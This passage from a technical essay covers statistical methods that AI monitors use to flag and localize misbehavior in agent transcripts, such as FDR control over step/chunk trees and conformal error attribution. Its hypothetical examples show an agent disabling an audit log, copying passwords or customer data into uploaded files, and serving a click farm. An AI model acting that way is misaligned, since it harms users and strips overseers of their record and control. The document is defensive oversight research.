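The verdict on one transcript also depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose a transcript has one suspicious step, with a p-value of 0.00003, and every flagged transcript has just one flagged step. TreeBH at 10% would report that step in a week when the monitor flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts, but not in a week when it flags ten. This dependence is reasonable for a queue of leads to review, since more real problems in a batch make each lead more credible, but it is hard to justify when the result is used as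 grounds for shutting down a deployment.

A conditional p-value is better suited to that decision because it measures how often a clean transcript, once flagged, would look this bad. Benjamini and Bogomolov point out that no single test can guarantee a valid conditional p-value for every selection rule, since a rule could select only the families in which the test will find something. The company must therefore know its selection rule or estimate the rule's effects from past false flags.

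A conditional p-value still isn't the chance that the accusation is wrong, as the 50 innocent transcripts in the example above show. Before acting against a single agent, the company should also check the accused step with evidence from outside the transcript.

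## How finely to report, and when no single part is to blame

A successful search flags the same fault several times. A monitor that finds the disabled audit log flags the transcript, chunk 6 and step 43, but a reviewer needs only step 43. Reviewers therefore usually want only the outer nodes, which are the flagged nodes with no flagged node beneath them. Leaving out the other flags can raise the share of findings that are false, even though those flags add nothing for the reviewer.

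A monitor might search a transcript of six steps, split into three chunks of two, and flag the transcript, all three chunks, step 1 in chunk 1 and step 3 in chunk 2. If chunk 3 is clean and the other five flags are correct, one flag in six is false. The outer nodes, which are the flagged nodes with nothing flagged inside them, are step 1, step 3 and chunk 3, so one outer node in three is false. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, by Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, gives an example with the same numbers, 1/6 before filtering and 1/3 after.

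The share of false alarms rises because a correct flag on a step usually comes with correct flags on its chunk and transcript, and the filter removes those. It removes false alarms less often. Everything beneath a clean node is also clean, so the filter removes a false alarm only if there is another one below it.

The effect can be much larger than a doubling. Katsevich and colleagues simulated 3,000 genetic variants in correlated blocks of 30, with a real effect in ten of the blocks. In one run, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% produced a list in which 8% of the variants were false findings. Geneticists normally report only the strongest variant in each block. After that filter, about five of the 14 remaining findings were false, or 36%. The share rose because each real effect had put many neighbouring variants on the original list, and the filter reduced them to one.

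Methods that limit the FWER don't have this problem, because a report with no false flags still has none after filtering. So a company can apply Meinshausen's rule and keep only the outer nodes. Testing a single level, such as the 64 steps, also avoids the problem, but it misses faults visible only in a whole chunk. Yekutieli's procedure can limit the outer-node FDR if all the p-values are independent. Limiting it to about 10% on a tree with three levels requires testing each family at about 1.7%.

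### Focused BH

Katsevich and colleagues propose a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, called Focused BH, that counts only the findings left after filtering. With m nodes in the tree, it uses the largest threshold t for which

m × t / (number of findings left after filtering at threshold t) ≤ q.

The numerator, m × t, is an upper bound on the average number of clean nodes with p-values of t or less. The filter may remove some of these nodes, so m × t can overestimate the average number left but not underestimate it. The ordinary procedure uses the same numerator but divides by all the flags, including those the reviewer never sees.

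The six-step transcript has ten nodes. Suppose the monitor scores each node separately, with the p-values below, and the limit is 10%. The remaining three steps have p-values of 0.3 or more.

| Node added | p-value, used as t | Findings left after filtering | 10t / number of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.001 | transcript | 0.01 |
| Chunk 1 | 0.002 | chunk 1 | 0.02 |
| Step 1 | 0.004 | step 1 | 0.04 |
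| Chunk 2 | 0.006 | step 1, chunk 2 | 0.03 |
| Step 3 | 0.015 | step 1, step 3 | 0.075 |
| Chunk 3 | 0.04 | step 1, step 3, chunk 3 | 0.13 |
| Step 5 | 0.12 | step 1, step 3, step 5 | 0.4 |

The ordinary procedure flags the first six nodes, including chunk 3, which is clean. Focused BH uses a threshold of 0.015 and reports steps 1 and 3. If step 3 had a p-value of 0.03, the largest acceptable threshold would be 0.006, and Focused BH would report step 1 and chunk 2. It reports a chunk when the evidence isn't precise enough to identify a step.

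### When the guarantee holds

The main theorem for Focused BH requires the p-values of all the nodes to be positively dependent (PRDS) and the filter to be monotonic, meaning that lower p-values and extra flags never reduce the number of findings left. The outer-node filter is monotonic on a tree. A new flag on a node above an existing finding does not change the findings. A new flag anywhere else either adds a finding or replaces one, because at most one of the nodes above it can have been an outer node.

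The theorem also covers parents whose p-values come from Simes's rule, if the steps' p-values are PRDS. But this version helps little with outer nodes. A chunk's Simes p-value is never lower than the lowest p-value among its steps, so whenever a chunk is flagged, at least one of its steps is flagged at the same threshold. Focused BH would then report only steps, and it would divide the limit among 73 nodes, whereas the ordinary procedure, run on the steps alone, divides it among 64.

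Focused BH is useful when a chunk can look more suspicious than any of its steps, for instance because a language model read it as a whole. PRDS then has to hold across levels, which is hard to verify. Katsevich and colleagues couldn't establish PRDS for their own simulation, which used a tree of 19,154 disease codes and computed parents' p-values with Fisher's rule, but the FDR stayed within its 10% limit.

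In that simulation, Focused BH found more than Yekutieli's procedure when the 50 real effects were scattered across the tree, and less when they were all in one branch. In data on about 500,000 people, Focused BH linked a genetic variant to 24 diagnoses in ten of the 22 classes of disease, while Yekutieli's procedure found links in only one class. If most bad transcripts have a single fault, a monitor's findings are scattered too, which favors Focused BH. But Focused BH needs every p-value in advance, so the monitor has to run all 73 tests on each transcript instead of zooming in.

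Focused BH is a poor choice for a single transcript with one fault. Only one finding is left after filtering, so at a 5% limit every node needs a p-value of at most 0.05/73, or 0.00068. Meinshausen's rule accepts a chunk at 0.00625 and a step at 0.00078, and its guarantee holds under any filter. Focused BH makes more sense for a large batch. With 20 findings among 1,000 transcripts and a limit of 10%, its cutoff is about 0.000027 for every node. TreeBH would accept a lone chunk at 0.00025, which is nine times looser, but it has no guarantee for a report that mixes chunks and steps.

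The company has to choose the filter before it sees the results. To decide afterwards between two filters, such as outer nodes and whole chunks, it can require the inequality to hold for both at q/2. The FDR is then at most q whichever report it picks.

A different filter, which keeps only the most suspicious step in each transcript, solves the earlier problem of one blatant transcript making others easier to flag. The 90 bad steps in that example would count as one finding. With 100,000 steps and a 10% limit, a step from a second transcript would then need a p-value of at most 0.000002, the same as under TreeBH. This filter is monotonic too, because extra flags never reduce the number of transcripts that contain a flag.

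The estimate m × t is often too high, since one false alarm can affect several nested nodes and the filter then keeps only the lowest. Katsevich and colleagues also tried estimating the number of false findings by running the filter on simulated data with no real effects. In the run with 3,000 variants, the new version found eight of the ten real effects and the original found six, and neither made false findings. They have no proof that the new version limits the FDR. A monitor could similarly count the outer nodes it reports in clean calibration transcripts at each threshold.

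### Overlapping windows

Fixed chunks can separate steps that belong together, such as writing a script at step 40 and running it at step 41. If the company used overlapping eight-step windows that started every four steps, both steps would be in the window covering steps 37 to 44. But most steps would then have two parents, so the structure would no longer be a tree.

On such a graph, the outer-node filter isn't monotonic, because flagging one step can replace two findings with one. The 64-step transcript now has 80 nodes (the transcript, 15 windows and 64 steps). Suppose the transcript has a p-value of 0.0005, the windows covering steps 37 to 44 and 41 to 48 both have 0.002, and nothing else is suspicious. At a 10% limit, Focused BH reports both windows, because 80 × 0.002/2 = 0.08, which is below the limit.

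If step 43, which is in both windows, now has a p-value of 0.0015, it replaces both windows as the only finding at a threshold of 0.002, and the estimate rises to 0.16. Lowering the threshold to 0.0015 only brings the estimate down to 0.12, so the procedure has to go down to 0.0005, where it reports only the transcript. Stronger evidence against step 43 has therefore made the report less specific.

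The proof for positive dependence doesn't cover this case. Katsevich and colleagues prove that the outer-node filter is safe on any graph if each clean node's p-value is independent of all the others, but this condition is unrealistic because overlapping windows share text. Their version for arbitrary dependence can use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which makes every cutoff about five times stricter with 80 nodes. They suggest that a method that limits the FWER may be simpler. *A multiple testing method for hypotheses structured in a Directed Acyclic Graph* gives one such method, which extends Meinshausen's rule to nodes with several parents.

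Another possibility is to give findings partial credit. Katsevich and colleagues describe a "soft" filter that gives more specific flagged nodes more weight, and lowers a node's weight if smaller flagged nodes cover some of the same items. Before any reduction for overlap, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of total items to items in the node. In a 64-step transcript, a single step would therefore count twice as much as an eight-step window, and the whole transcript would have zero weight. This filter is monotonic on any graph, so the guarantee for positive dependence applies again.

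### Weighted p-values and a search based on e-values

Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, make Focused BH more sensitive where bad nodes cluster. Their Weighted Focused BH multiplies each p-value by a weight before applying the procedure. In a tree whose families are all the same size, the weight is an estimate of the share of clean nodes among a node and its siblings:

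(1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × number of siblings, including the node itself).

With λ = 0.5, a chunk of eight steps with only one p-value above 0.5 gets a weight of 2/4, which halves all its p-values. But a chunk with one bad step and seven clean ones has 3.5 p-values above 0.5 on average, which gives a weight of about 1.1. The method therefore helps find repeated misbehavior in one place but slightly hurts the search for a single bad step.

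The weighted version's gain on real data is modest. On a family tree of Chlamydiae bacteria with 41 nodes and a 20% limit, Bogomolov and Nandi report 23 discoveries for the weighted version, 21 for Focused BH and 20 for Yekutieli's procedure. In simulations on a tree with 550 nodes, the weighted version often had considerably more power than the top-down methods. These comparisons used a filter that keeps a node only if every node above it is flagged, so they don't measure the gain for outer nodes. The proof requires independent p-values, although the FDR seemed to stay within its limit in simulations with positive dependence.

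E-values avoid assumptions about dependence altogether. Gablenz and Sabatti (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, have the same goal of reporting precise findings. In their illustration, two of ten flags are false, but so are two of the five most specific ones. Their method starts from an e-value for every candidate segment and chooses the most valuable set of segments that don't overlap. A segment's value could be 1 divided by its length, so that one step is worth as much as eight windows of eight steps. Every segment in the report must have an e-value of at least

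(number of candidates) / (α × number of segments reported).

This condition keeps the FDR at or below α however the e-values depend on each other, so the windows can overlap. With the 80 candidates above and α = 10%, a lone finding needs an e-value of at least 800, and two findings need at least 400 each. Suppose step 43 has an e-value of 500, the window covering steps 41 to 48 has 900, and the window covering steps 9 to 16 has 450. Step 43's e-value is too low for it to be reported alone, but the method can report it together with steps 9 to 16, which is the most valuable report available.

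However, each extra candidate raises the evidence required for all the others. An e-value based on a score's rank among n clean items can't exceed n + 1, so reporting a single finding among 80 candidates would require at least 799 clean calibration items of the same kind.

Gablenz and Sabatti get their e-values from knockoffs, the artificial decoys for genetic variants mentioned earlier, and apply the method to data from the UK Biobank. The selection method works with any valid e-values, but a company would need another source for them, because there's no obvious way to write a decoy step that is statistically interchangeable with an agent's original step.

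### A flagged whole with no flagged part

Sometimes the monitor flags a transcript but none of its chunks, or a chunk but none of its steps. Bogomolov and colleagues prove that TreeBH with Simes p-values prevents this, but their proof covers only error limits that are the same at every level or looser further down. If the company allows 10% errors for chunks and only 5% for steps, a chunk can be flagged without any of its steps being flagged. If a language model scores the transcript as a whole, no choice of limits guarantees that any part will be flagged, because the score needn't depend on the scores of the parts.

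The selective FDR counts a flagged parent with no flagged children as having no error, so a monitor could wrongly flag 50 transcripts, flag no steps in any of them, and have a step-level error of zero. Bogomolov and colleagues show that when every flagged parent has a flagged child, the selective FDR for parents is never higher than the one for children. Otherwise, the company needs to check the limit at each level separately.

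A flagged transcript may have no flagged chunk because it is clean, because the test missed a bad chunk, or because the harm is visible only in the transcript as a whole. When bad transcripts are rare, the first explanation is usually by far the most common. In the earlier base-rate example, the monitor flagged 999 clean transcripts and 90 bad ones, and each chunk test had a 5% false alarm rate and 90% detection. If errors are independent, about 663 of the clean transcripts and six of the bad ones have no flagged chunk, so 99% of this group is clean.

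If ten of the 90 bad transcripts were harmful only as a whole, about seven of those ten would join the group, but they would make up only about 1% of it. A company that reads 50 transcripts a week can't read the whole group to find seven. It could first retest each whole transcript with fresh evidence, or compare the transcript's score with the scores of transcripts the monitor had falsely flagged before.

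The monitor is more likely to miss individual bad steps when a chunk contains many that are only slightly bad, even if it has good evidence against the chunk as a whole. Suppose each of the eight steps in a chunk scores, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the clean mean, and the chunk's score weights them equally. If the scores are independent, the chunk passes Meinshausen's threshold 96% of the time. Each step passes its own threshold only about 5% of the time, so about two-thirds of the time no step passes.

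More evidence about each step, such as the output of a script that checks what each command changed, can help in this case. But a more specific report isn't always better. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* (2019), a paper on gut bacteria, argues that researchers should report a genus if most of its species are linked to a disease, and list the species if only a few are. Similarly, if an agent misbehaved throughout a transcript, a reviewer would rather receive the transcript with a note saying so than a list of 90 steps.

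### Harm that no single part shows

Sumers and colleagues built their summarization tool partly to catch harm that appears only in aggregate. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't easily tell these apart, because the difference is in the pattern across many interactions. A model that reads hundreds of summaries together can detect that pattern.

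Here, a whole may not be clean even when all its parts are. Meinshausen's guarantee doesn't depend on clean parts making a clean whole. Neither does Focused BH's main theorem, as long as each node's p-value is valid for that node and the p-values are positively dependent.

TreeBH's main theorem does depend on it. The bigger problem is that building a transcript's p-value from its steps guarantees a flagged step in every flagged transcript, but detects joint harm, such as a click farm, only by luck. If every click is clean, the steps' p-values look like those of any clean transcript, and so does the p-value that Simes's rule computes from them. To detect joint harm, the company needs a separate score for the whole transcript, and must accept that some flagged transcripts will have no flagged step.

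In such cases, a rule can report the smallest flagged node and mark it as not localized. This node is the outer node of its branch, so Focused BH already counts it as a finding, and the finding is correct if the node isn't clean. The mark should mean only that no smaller part of the node was flagged. It shouldn't imply that the parts are clean or that the harm is joint, because the step tests could have missed a bad step.

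The smallest flagged node can be much larger than the harm. If an agent copies a password into a file at step 12 and uploads the file at step 52, only the whole transcript contains both steps, since eight-step windows are too short even if they overlap. The harm can also extend beyond one transcript. Sumers and colleagues usually combine all of one user's interactions. In a tree of tests, this would add a user level above the transcripts. For a click farm, the interactions cited in their reports show the reviewer the pattern, but no single interaction is the cause.

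### Removing segments in turn

A company could look for joint harm by deleting one chunk at a time and having the monitor read what remains. Except in the last row, the table shows what should happen if the monitor makes no errors.

| What is wrong | Transcript with one chunk removed | Each chunk alone |
|---|---|---|
| One bad chunk | Clean only without that chunk | That chunk flagged |
| Two chunks, each bad | Always flagged | Both flagged |
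| Two chunks, harmful only together | Clean without either one | None flagged |
| A click farm across all chunks | Always flagged | None flagged |
| Nothing (a false alarm) | May pass whichever chunk is missing | None flagged |

If the monitor tests all eight shortened transcripts at 5% and flags every one, the company can report that no single chunk accounts for the harm, without correcting for the eight tests. If one chunk were the only cause, the transcript without it would be clean, so the report would be wrong only if the monitor raised a false alarm on that version. This happens at most 5% of the time.

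The password example is harder because the evidence is a flag that disappears, which can also happen if the test missed something or the first score was unusually high by chance. Before concluding that two chunks are harmful only together, the company would need to know how often the monitor misses harm in shortened transcripts. It could estimate this by planting known harmful pairs in ordinary transcripts.

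The p-values also need their own calibration. A transcript with a missing chunk may look odd, because files appear without being created and commands refer to earlier commands that are missing. The company should therefore compare it with clean transcripts that have also lost a chunk. The remaining text may still describe the missing part, for instance if the agent later mentions that it turned off the audit log. The monitor could then flag this text even though it contains no harmful action, so the company would have to delete such references too.

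The closest existing method removes p-values instead of text. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* tests the children first, then tests their parent using only the children it didn't flag. Those children all have p-values above the cutoff c, so the method rescales each p-value p to (p − c)/(1 − c), which makes a clean child's value evenly spread between 0 and 1 again. With a cutoff of 0.01, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.02. The method then combines the rescaled values into the parent's p-value.

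This would help a monitor determine whether chunk 6 contains anything suspicious besides step 43. The guarantee requires independent p-values within each level. The method uses only the scores of single steps, so it can't detect joint harm. The paper avoids testing a parent on the underlying data with the flagged children removed, partly because the earlier decisions make such a test's behavior hard to work out. The same difficulty arises when a monitor rereads shortened transcripts, if it uses earlier flags to choose which chunks to delete. Deleting every chunk in turn avoids that choice but requires reading about seven times the length of the original transcript.

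## Finding the one step that went wrong in a transcript known to have failed

Every method so far has had to allow for the possibility that nothing is wrong. But if a customer never received a promised refund, or a program no longer compiles, the company knows that the agent failed and only needs to find out where. It can then ask for a short run of steps that contains the mistake with a chosen probability, such as 80%. This probability is called the coverage.

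*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build such a set. The goal is to find the decisive error, which the paper defines as the earliest error that the agents can't recover from. Calibration needs failed transcripts in which someone has marked that step. It doesn't need clean transcripts or a correction for the number of steps, because the guarantee covers only the decisive error in each transcript.

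This definition suits failed tasks better than misconduct. Turning off the audit log at step 43 doesn't stop the agent from speeding up the build, so it isn't a decisive error in this sense. A company could instead label the first step that contains what its monitor looks for. The proofs work for any label that means the same thing in the calibration transcripts and the new ones.

### Five ways to build the set

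All five methods start with a model's score for how likely each step is to be the decisive error. The simplest, plain conformal prediction, ignores the order of the steps. It sets a threshold that about 80% of the decisive errors in the labelled failures reach, then reports every step in a new transcript that reaches it. These steps can be scattered, which makes them harder to review.

The leaf-to-root method always reports one contiguous segment. It repeatedly splits the transcript in half to form a tree, then starts at the most suspicious single step and moves up through the larger segments containing it until a segment's score passes a calibrated threshold. It can only report segments created by these splits. In a 64-step transcript, the first split falls between steps 32 and 33, so the method can report them together only by reporting the whole transcript.

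Feng and colleagues' own methods remove steps from the ends of the transcript. Left filtering scores each segment by summing its steps' scores and dividing by the length of the transcript. It then reports the longest segment that runs to the end of the transcript and scores at or below a threshold. The whole transcript's score is defined as infinite. Right filtering does the same with segments that start at the first step, and two-way filtering reports the overlap between the segments these two methods report.

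Suppose a failed transcript has six steps and the decisive error is step 4.

| Step | Step's score | Score from this step to the end | Score from the start to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | ∞ | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.02 | ∞ |

The company has nine labelled failures. It scores the stretch of each one from the decisive error to the end, and gets 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.24. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.17. In the new transcript, the stretch from step 4 scores 0.16 and the one from step 3 scores 0.19, so left filtering reports steps 4 to 6.

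Right filtering with the same threshold would report steps 1 to 4. Two-way filtering calibrates on the larger of the two scores, so its threshold is usually higher. With a threshold of 0.19, it would keep steps 3 to 6 from one side and steps 1 to 4 from the other, and report the steps in both sets, 3 and 4.

### Why the coverage holds

With left filtering, the reported set contains the decisive error exactly when the stretch starting at that error scores at or below the threshold. If it does, the longest permitted stretch starts at the error or earlier. If it scores above the threshold, so does every longer stretch, because adding steps never lowers a stretch's score, and the reported set must start after the error.

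The second part is the ranking argument behind conformal p-values. With n labelled failures, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the new failure is exchangeable with the labelled ones and there are no ties, its score is at or below the threshold with probability

k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, k/(n + 1) is 8/10, or exactly 80%. By the same formula, coverage is less than 1/(n + 1) above the target. Ties can only raise coverage. The calibration set needs at least four failures for 80% coverage and 19 for 95%.

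An error at step 1 has an infinite score. If more than about a fifth of the labelled failures went wrong at step 1, the threshold for 80% coverage is also infinite, and left filtering returns the whole transcript every time. This gives 100% coverage but doesn't narrow the search for the error.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind conformal methods are hard to maintain for agents, because each decision changes the situations that follow. Feng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating a whole transcript as one data point, so its steps can depend on each other in any way. Their method still requires new failures to resemble the labelled ones.

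### Results on real and synthetic failures

The real failures come from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It has 184 failed transcripts from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Annotators marked the decisive error in each transcript. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

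Feng and colleagues made the synthetic failures using two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k and MATH) and two multi-agent frameworks (DyLAN and MACNET). They picked a step at random, instructed the agent to make a mistake there, and kept the run if it failed. This gave 1,200 failures for each of the four combinations of problem set and framework. They also sampled the GSM8k failures to create subsets with mostly early, middle or late errors.

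On MATH, every method's average coverage over 1,000 random splits of the data met or exceeded the target, as the theory predicts. The methods differed much more in how many steps they removed.

Scores from a plain prompt to the small model gpt-4o-mini ranked the decisive error above another step only 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the scores from four prompts with different roles raised this to 55.4%, and fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters raised it to 76.2%. The prompts even included the correct answer to the problem, which a monitor usually wouldn't have.

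The fine-tuned model also has a reported accuracy of 73%, compared with 12% for random guessing. These two figures may not measure the same thing, because before fine-tuning the model had a reported accuracy of 51% even though it ranked steps no better than chance.

The table gives the average share of each transcript that the methods removed at 80% coverage. The GSM8k columns use DyLAN. Who&When was too small for fine-tuning.

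| Method | Who&When, plain prompt | GSM8k with early errors, plain prompt | GSM8k with early errors, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | 20% | 21% | 78% |
| Leaf-to-root | 21% | 58% | 69% |
| Left filtering | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Right filtering | 31% | 64% | 65% |
| Two-way filtering | 19% | 17% | 18% |

The best result on real failures is a 31% reduction, which leaves the reviewer more than two-thirds of the transcript to check. Right filtering did best there because the errors in Who&When tend to come early. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the method based on where errors fall in the calibration data.

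They count it as an advantage that filtering works about equally well with a poor scorer, but this also means that a good scorer adds almost nothing. If a scorer gave every step the same score, right filtering would keep the same opening share of every transcript, whatever the steps contained. Most of the 64% probably comes from knowing that errors occur early. A comparison with a rule that uses only position would settle this, but the experiments don't include one.

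With left filtering, stronger evidence against the step that went wrong can remove that step from the report, because the method stops just before the step that would push the total over the threshold. If the model had been surer about step 4 in the example and scored it 0.90, the stretch from step 4 would have scored 0.21, and the method would have reported only steps 5 and 6.

Calibration can't fully solve this. Suppose every transcript has ten steps, and a perfect scorer gives the decisive error 1 and every other step 0. The stretch that starts at the error then scores 0.1, unless the error is at step 1. If first-step errors are rare, the threshold is therefore 0.1, and left filtering reports steps 2 to 10. Plain conformal prediction would report only the decisive error.

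The company could improve the result by calibrating on the stretch that starts just after the error, then adding one step to the front of the set that left filtering returns. The same proof gives the same coverage, and with a perfect scorer the set would start exactly at the error. Feng and colleagues didn't test this version.

Filtering can save computation. The GSM8k transcripts averaged 8.5 steps, and plain conformal prediction, the leaf-to-root method and two-way filtering scored every step. Right filtering needed 3.1 scoring calls per transcript when errors were early, and left filtering needed 3.7 when they were late. These savings disappear if a model reads the whole transcript in one call instead of scoring steps one at a time.

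### Restarting the agents before the error

Feng and colleagues mainly use these sets for automatic recovery. The system restarts from the first step in the set, with the failed attempt included in the prompt. They tested this on 100 MACNET transcripts for each version of GSM8k and compared it with restarting from the single most suspicious step.

After restarts based on left filtering, the agents solved 77% of the tasks with early errors, 68% with middle errors and 75% with late errors. Restarting at the most suspicious step gave 76%, 67% and 71%. All three differences are within one standard deviation, so there is no clear evidence that the conformal set helped.

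Although the most suspicious step carries no guarantee, it was also a safer restart point than left filtering's for middle and late errors. It was at or before the decisive error 86% of the time, compared with 81% and 82% for left filtering. With early errors, left filtering made the agents redo 90% of the steps, which is close to starting over. The experiment didn't test starting over completely, which right filtering, the best method on Who&When, would always require because its set begins at step 1.

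### Better scorers and doubtful labels

Models have become much better at finding the decisive error since Who&When came out. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes between steps, selects up to four candidates and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how often each approach identified the exact step.

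| Approach | Long transcripts | Short transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% | 19% |
| Binary search | 7% | 17% |
| One prompt with the whole transcript (GPT-4o) | 5% | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues' method (GPT-4o) | 33% | 50% |
| Direct prompting of 2026 models | 25–39% | 43–52% |

Binary search is the closest of these to zooming in. The model judges which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. With the models of the time, it did slightly worse than chance on short transcripts. The 2026 figures come from a different selection of transcripts. Going by the percentages, there were only 28 long ones, so each one counts for 3.6 percentage points.

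Scores can also come from classifiers trained on a model's activations, which Zheng and colleagues tested on small models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified the right step in 48% of short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Plain conformal prediction could work well with a scorer like that. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) scores steps using failed transcripts whose errors haven't been marked. That would reduce the labelling needed for training, but calibration would still need transcripts with marked errors.

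Synthetic failures come with labels, because the position of each injected error is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. But injected errors can be recognisable for the wrong reasons, such as the wording of a single step, as Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their simple word-counting classifier, which reads the reasoning in one step at a time and never compares steps, found the injected error in 95% of transcripts from one agent system and 100% from another.

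In another dataset that Xu and Gao examined, a similar word classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. Even so, a threshold calibrated on injected errors could give far less than 80% coverage on natural failures. Feng and colleagues trained and tested their fine-tuned scorer on injected errors, so its 76% may partly reflect such clues.

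Some failures have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer service runs and checked after every change to the database whether the task could still succeed. Only 66 runs (11%) contained a step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up.

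On data labelled this way, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. A conformal method could therefore reach 80% coverage by reporting little more than the last step, which wouldn't help anyone understand the failure. On the failures that replay could confirm, choosing the last step was close to chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only position. The 31% figure on Who&When should also be compared with the best such rule.

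### After a false alarm

A monitor's flag is weaker evidence of a bad step than a failed task is, because the flagged transcript may be clean. The methods can still report steps from a clean transcript. In the six-step example, left filtering would report steps 2 to 6 if every step of a clean transcript scored 0.05. If a harmless deletion at step 3 scored 0.90 and the other steps 0.05, left filtering would report steps 4 to 6, the same set as for the real failure. Plain conformal prediction may report nothing when all the scores are low, but a transcript that the monitor flagged probably has at least one high score.

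Suppose the monitor flags 100 transcripts, half of them are bad, and 80% coverage holds among the bad ones. The set contains a real error in 40 of the 50 bad transcripts and in none of the 50 clean ones. Only 40% of the reported sets therefore contain a real error. In general, the share is

(share of flagged transcripts that are bad) × (coverage among those).

In the earlier base-rate example, 90 of 1,089 flagged transcripts were bad, so at 80% coverage only about 7% of the sets would contain a real error. Even if half the flagged transcripts were bad, raising coverage from 80% to 95% would increase that share only from 40% to 47.5%, and the sets would get longer. The company would gain more from flagging transcripts more accurately.

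Choosing the steps more cleverly cannot avoid this. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, study a detector that watches a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data appear to have changed. They want a set of past moments that contains the true time of the change. They prove that such a set can have 95% coverage for every possible time of change only if the detector has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is because a set of past moments cannot contain the true time if the alarm comes before the change.

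The method tests each past moment as a possible time of change and reports those it can't rule out. Its coverage guarantee holds only when the alarm comes at or after the change. It works with any detector, but it assumes that everything after the change looks different, so it doesn't suit an agent that takes one bad step and then carries on as before.

A company needs one guarantee for false alarms and a separate one for finding the step that went wrong. It could restore coverage over all flagged transcripts with a single guarantee by letting the set include the answer "nothing is wrong" and calibrating on all of them, including the false alarms. But that coverage would not be useful, because when 92% of flagged transcripts are clean, a method that always answers "nothing is wrong" has 92% coverage without finding any faulty steps.

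### Calibrating on the failures that the monitor flagged

If the company uses these sets only after a flag, it should calibrate them on failures that the monitor also flagged, which are usually the more blatant ones. For left filtering, more suspicious transcripts tend to have higher scores, so a threshold based on all known failures would be too low for the flagged ones, and coverage would drop below 80%. Plain conformal prediction calibrated on all known failures would instead tend to produce larger sets than necessary, because the bad steps in flagged transcripts stand out more.

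How far coverage can fall among flagged failures depends on how many failures the monitor flags. Suppose coverage is 80% over all failures. If the monitor flags 90% of them, coverage among the flagged ones must be between 78% and 89%. If it flags only half, coverage among those could be as low as 60%, because the sets might contain the error in every failure that the monitor missed.

*Confidence on the Focal* cites a case from drug discovery in which prediction sets were supposed to miss the truth 1% of the time, but missed it more than 30% of the time among the drug candidates that looked promising. As with false alarms, the remedy is for the company to run the monitor on its labelled failures and calibrate only on those the monitor flags.

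This reference set fills much more slowly than the one made of false flags. In the base-rate example, 100,000 transcripts would yield 90 flagged failures, and reviewers reading 50 transcripts a week would need about 22 weeks to go through all 1,089 flags. Even with 90 labelled failures, actual coverage would vary by about four percentage points from one calibration set to another. Planting errors would be quicker, but the company would have to check that they resemble real ones, and the monitor would have to flag them too.

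### Transcripts with several errors

Long transcripts often contain more than one mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset, TRAIL, with 841 errors in 148 transcripts, an average of nearly six each. Who&When marks only the earliest decisive error, so a set calibrated on it can satisfy its guarantee while leaving out every later error. That may be acceptable for restarting an agent, but not for a safety review. If an agent copies customer data at step 12 and turns off the audit log at step 43, the reviewer needs to see both.

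Researchers define the step that went wrong in different ways. When no single correction would rescue the task, *DCFA* (2026) picks the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead marks every step that contributed to the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps, because a task can often be done correctly in more than one way, and collects a set of plausible answers with reasons.

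The conformal proof also covers transcripts with several bad steps, if the company marks all of them in the calibration transcripts. With plain conformal prediction, the company would calibrate on the least suspicious bad step in each transcript. The reported set then has an 80% probability of containing every bad step, though it may need to be large. Feng and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee, which limits how many bad steps the set leaves out.

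Left filtering needs no change. Its set always runs to the end of the transcript, so if it contains the first error, it contains all the later ones. In the example with errors at steps 12 and 43, a set that covers both would have at least 53 of the 64 steps. Two-way filtering could drop the steps after 43, but its set would still have at least 32 steps, 30 of them between the two errors. When errors are far apart, plain conformal prediction works better because its set can leave out the steps in between.

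## Three complete localization rules and what they cost

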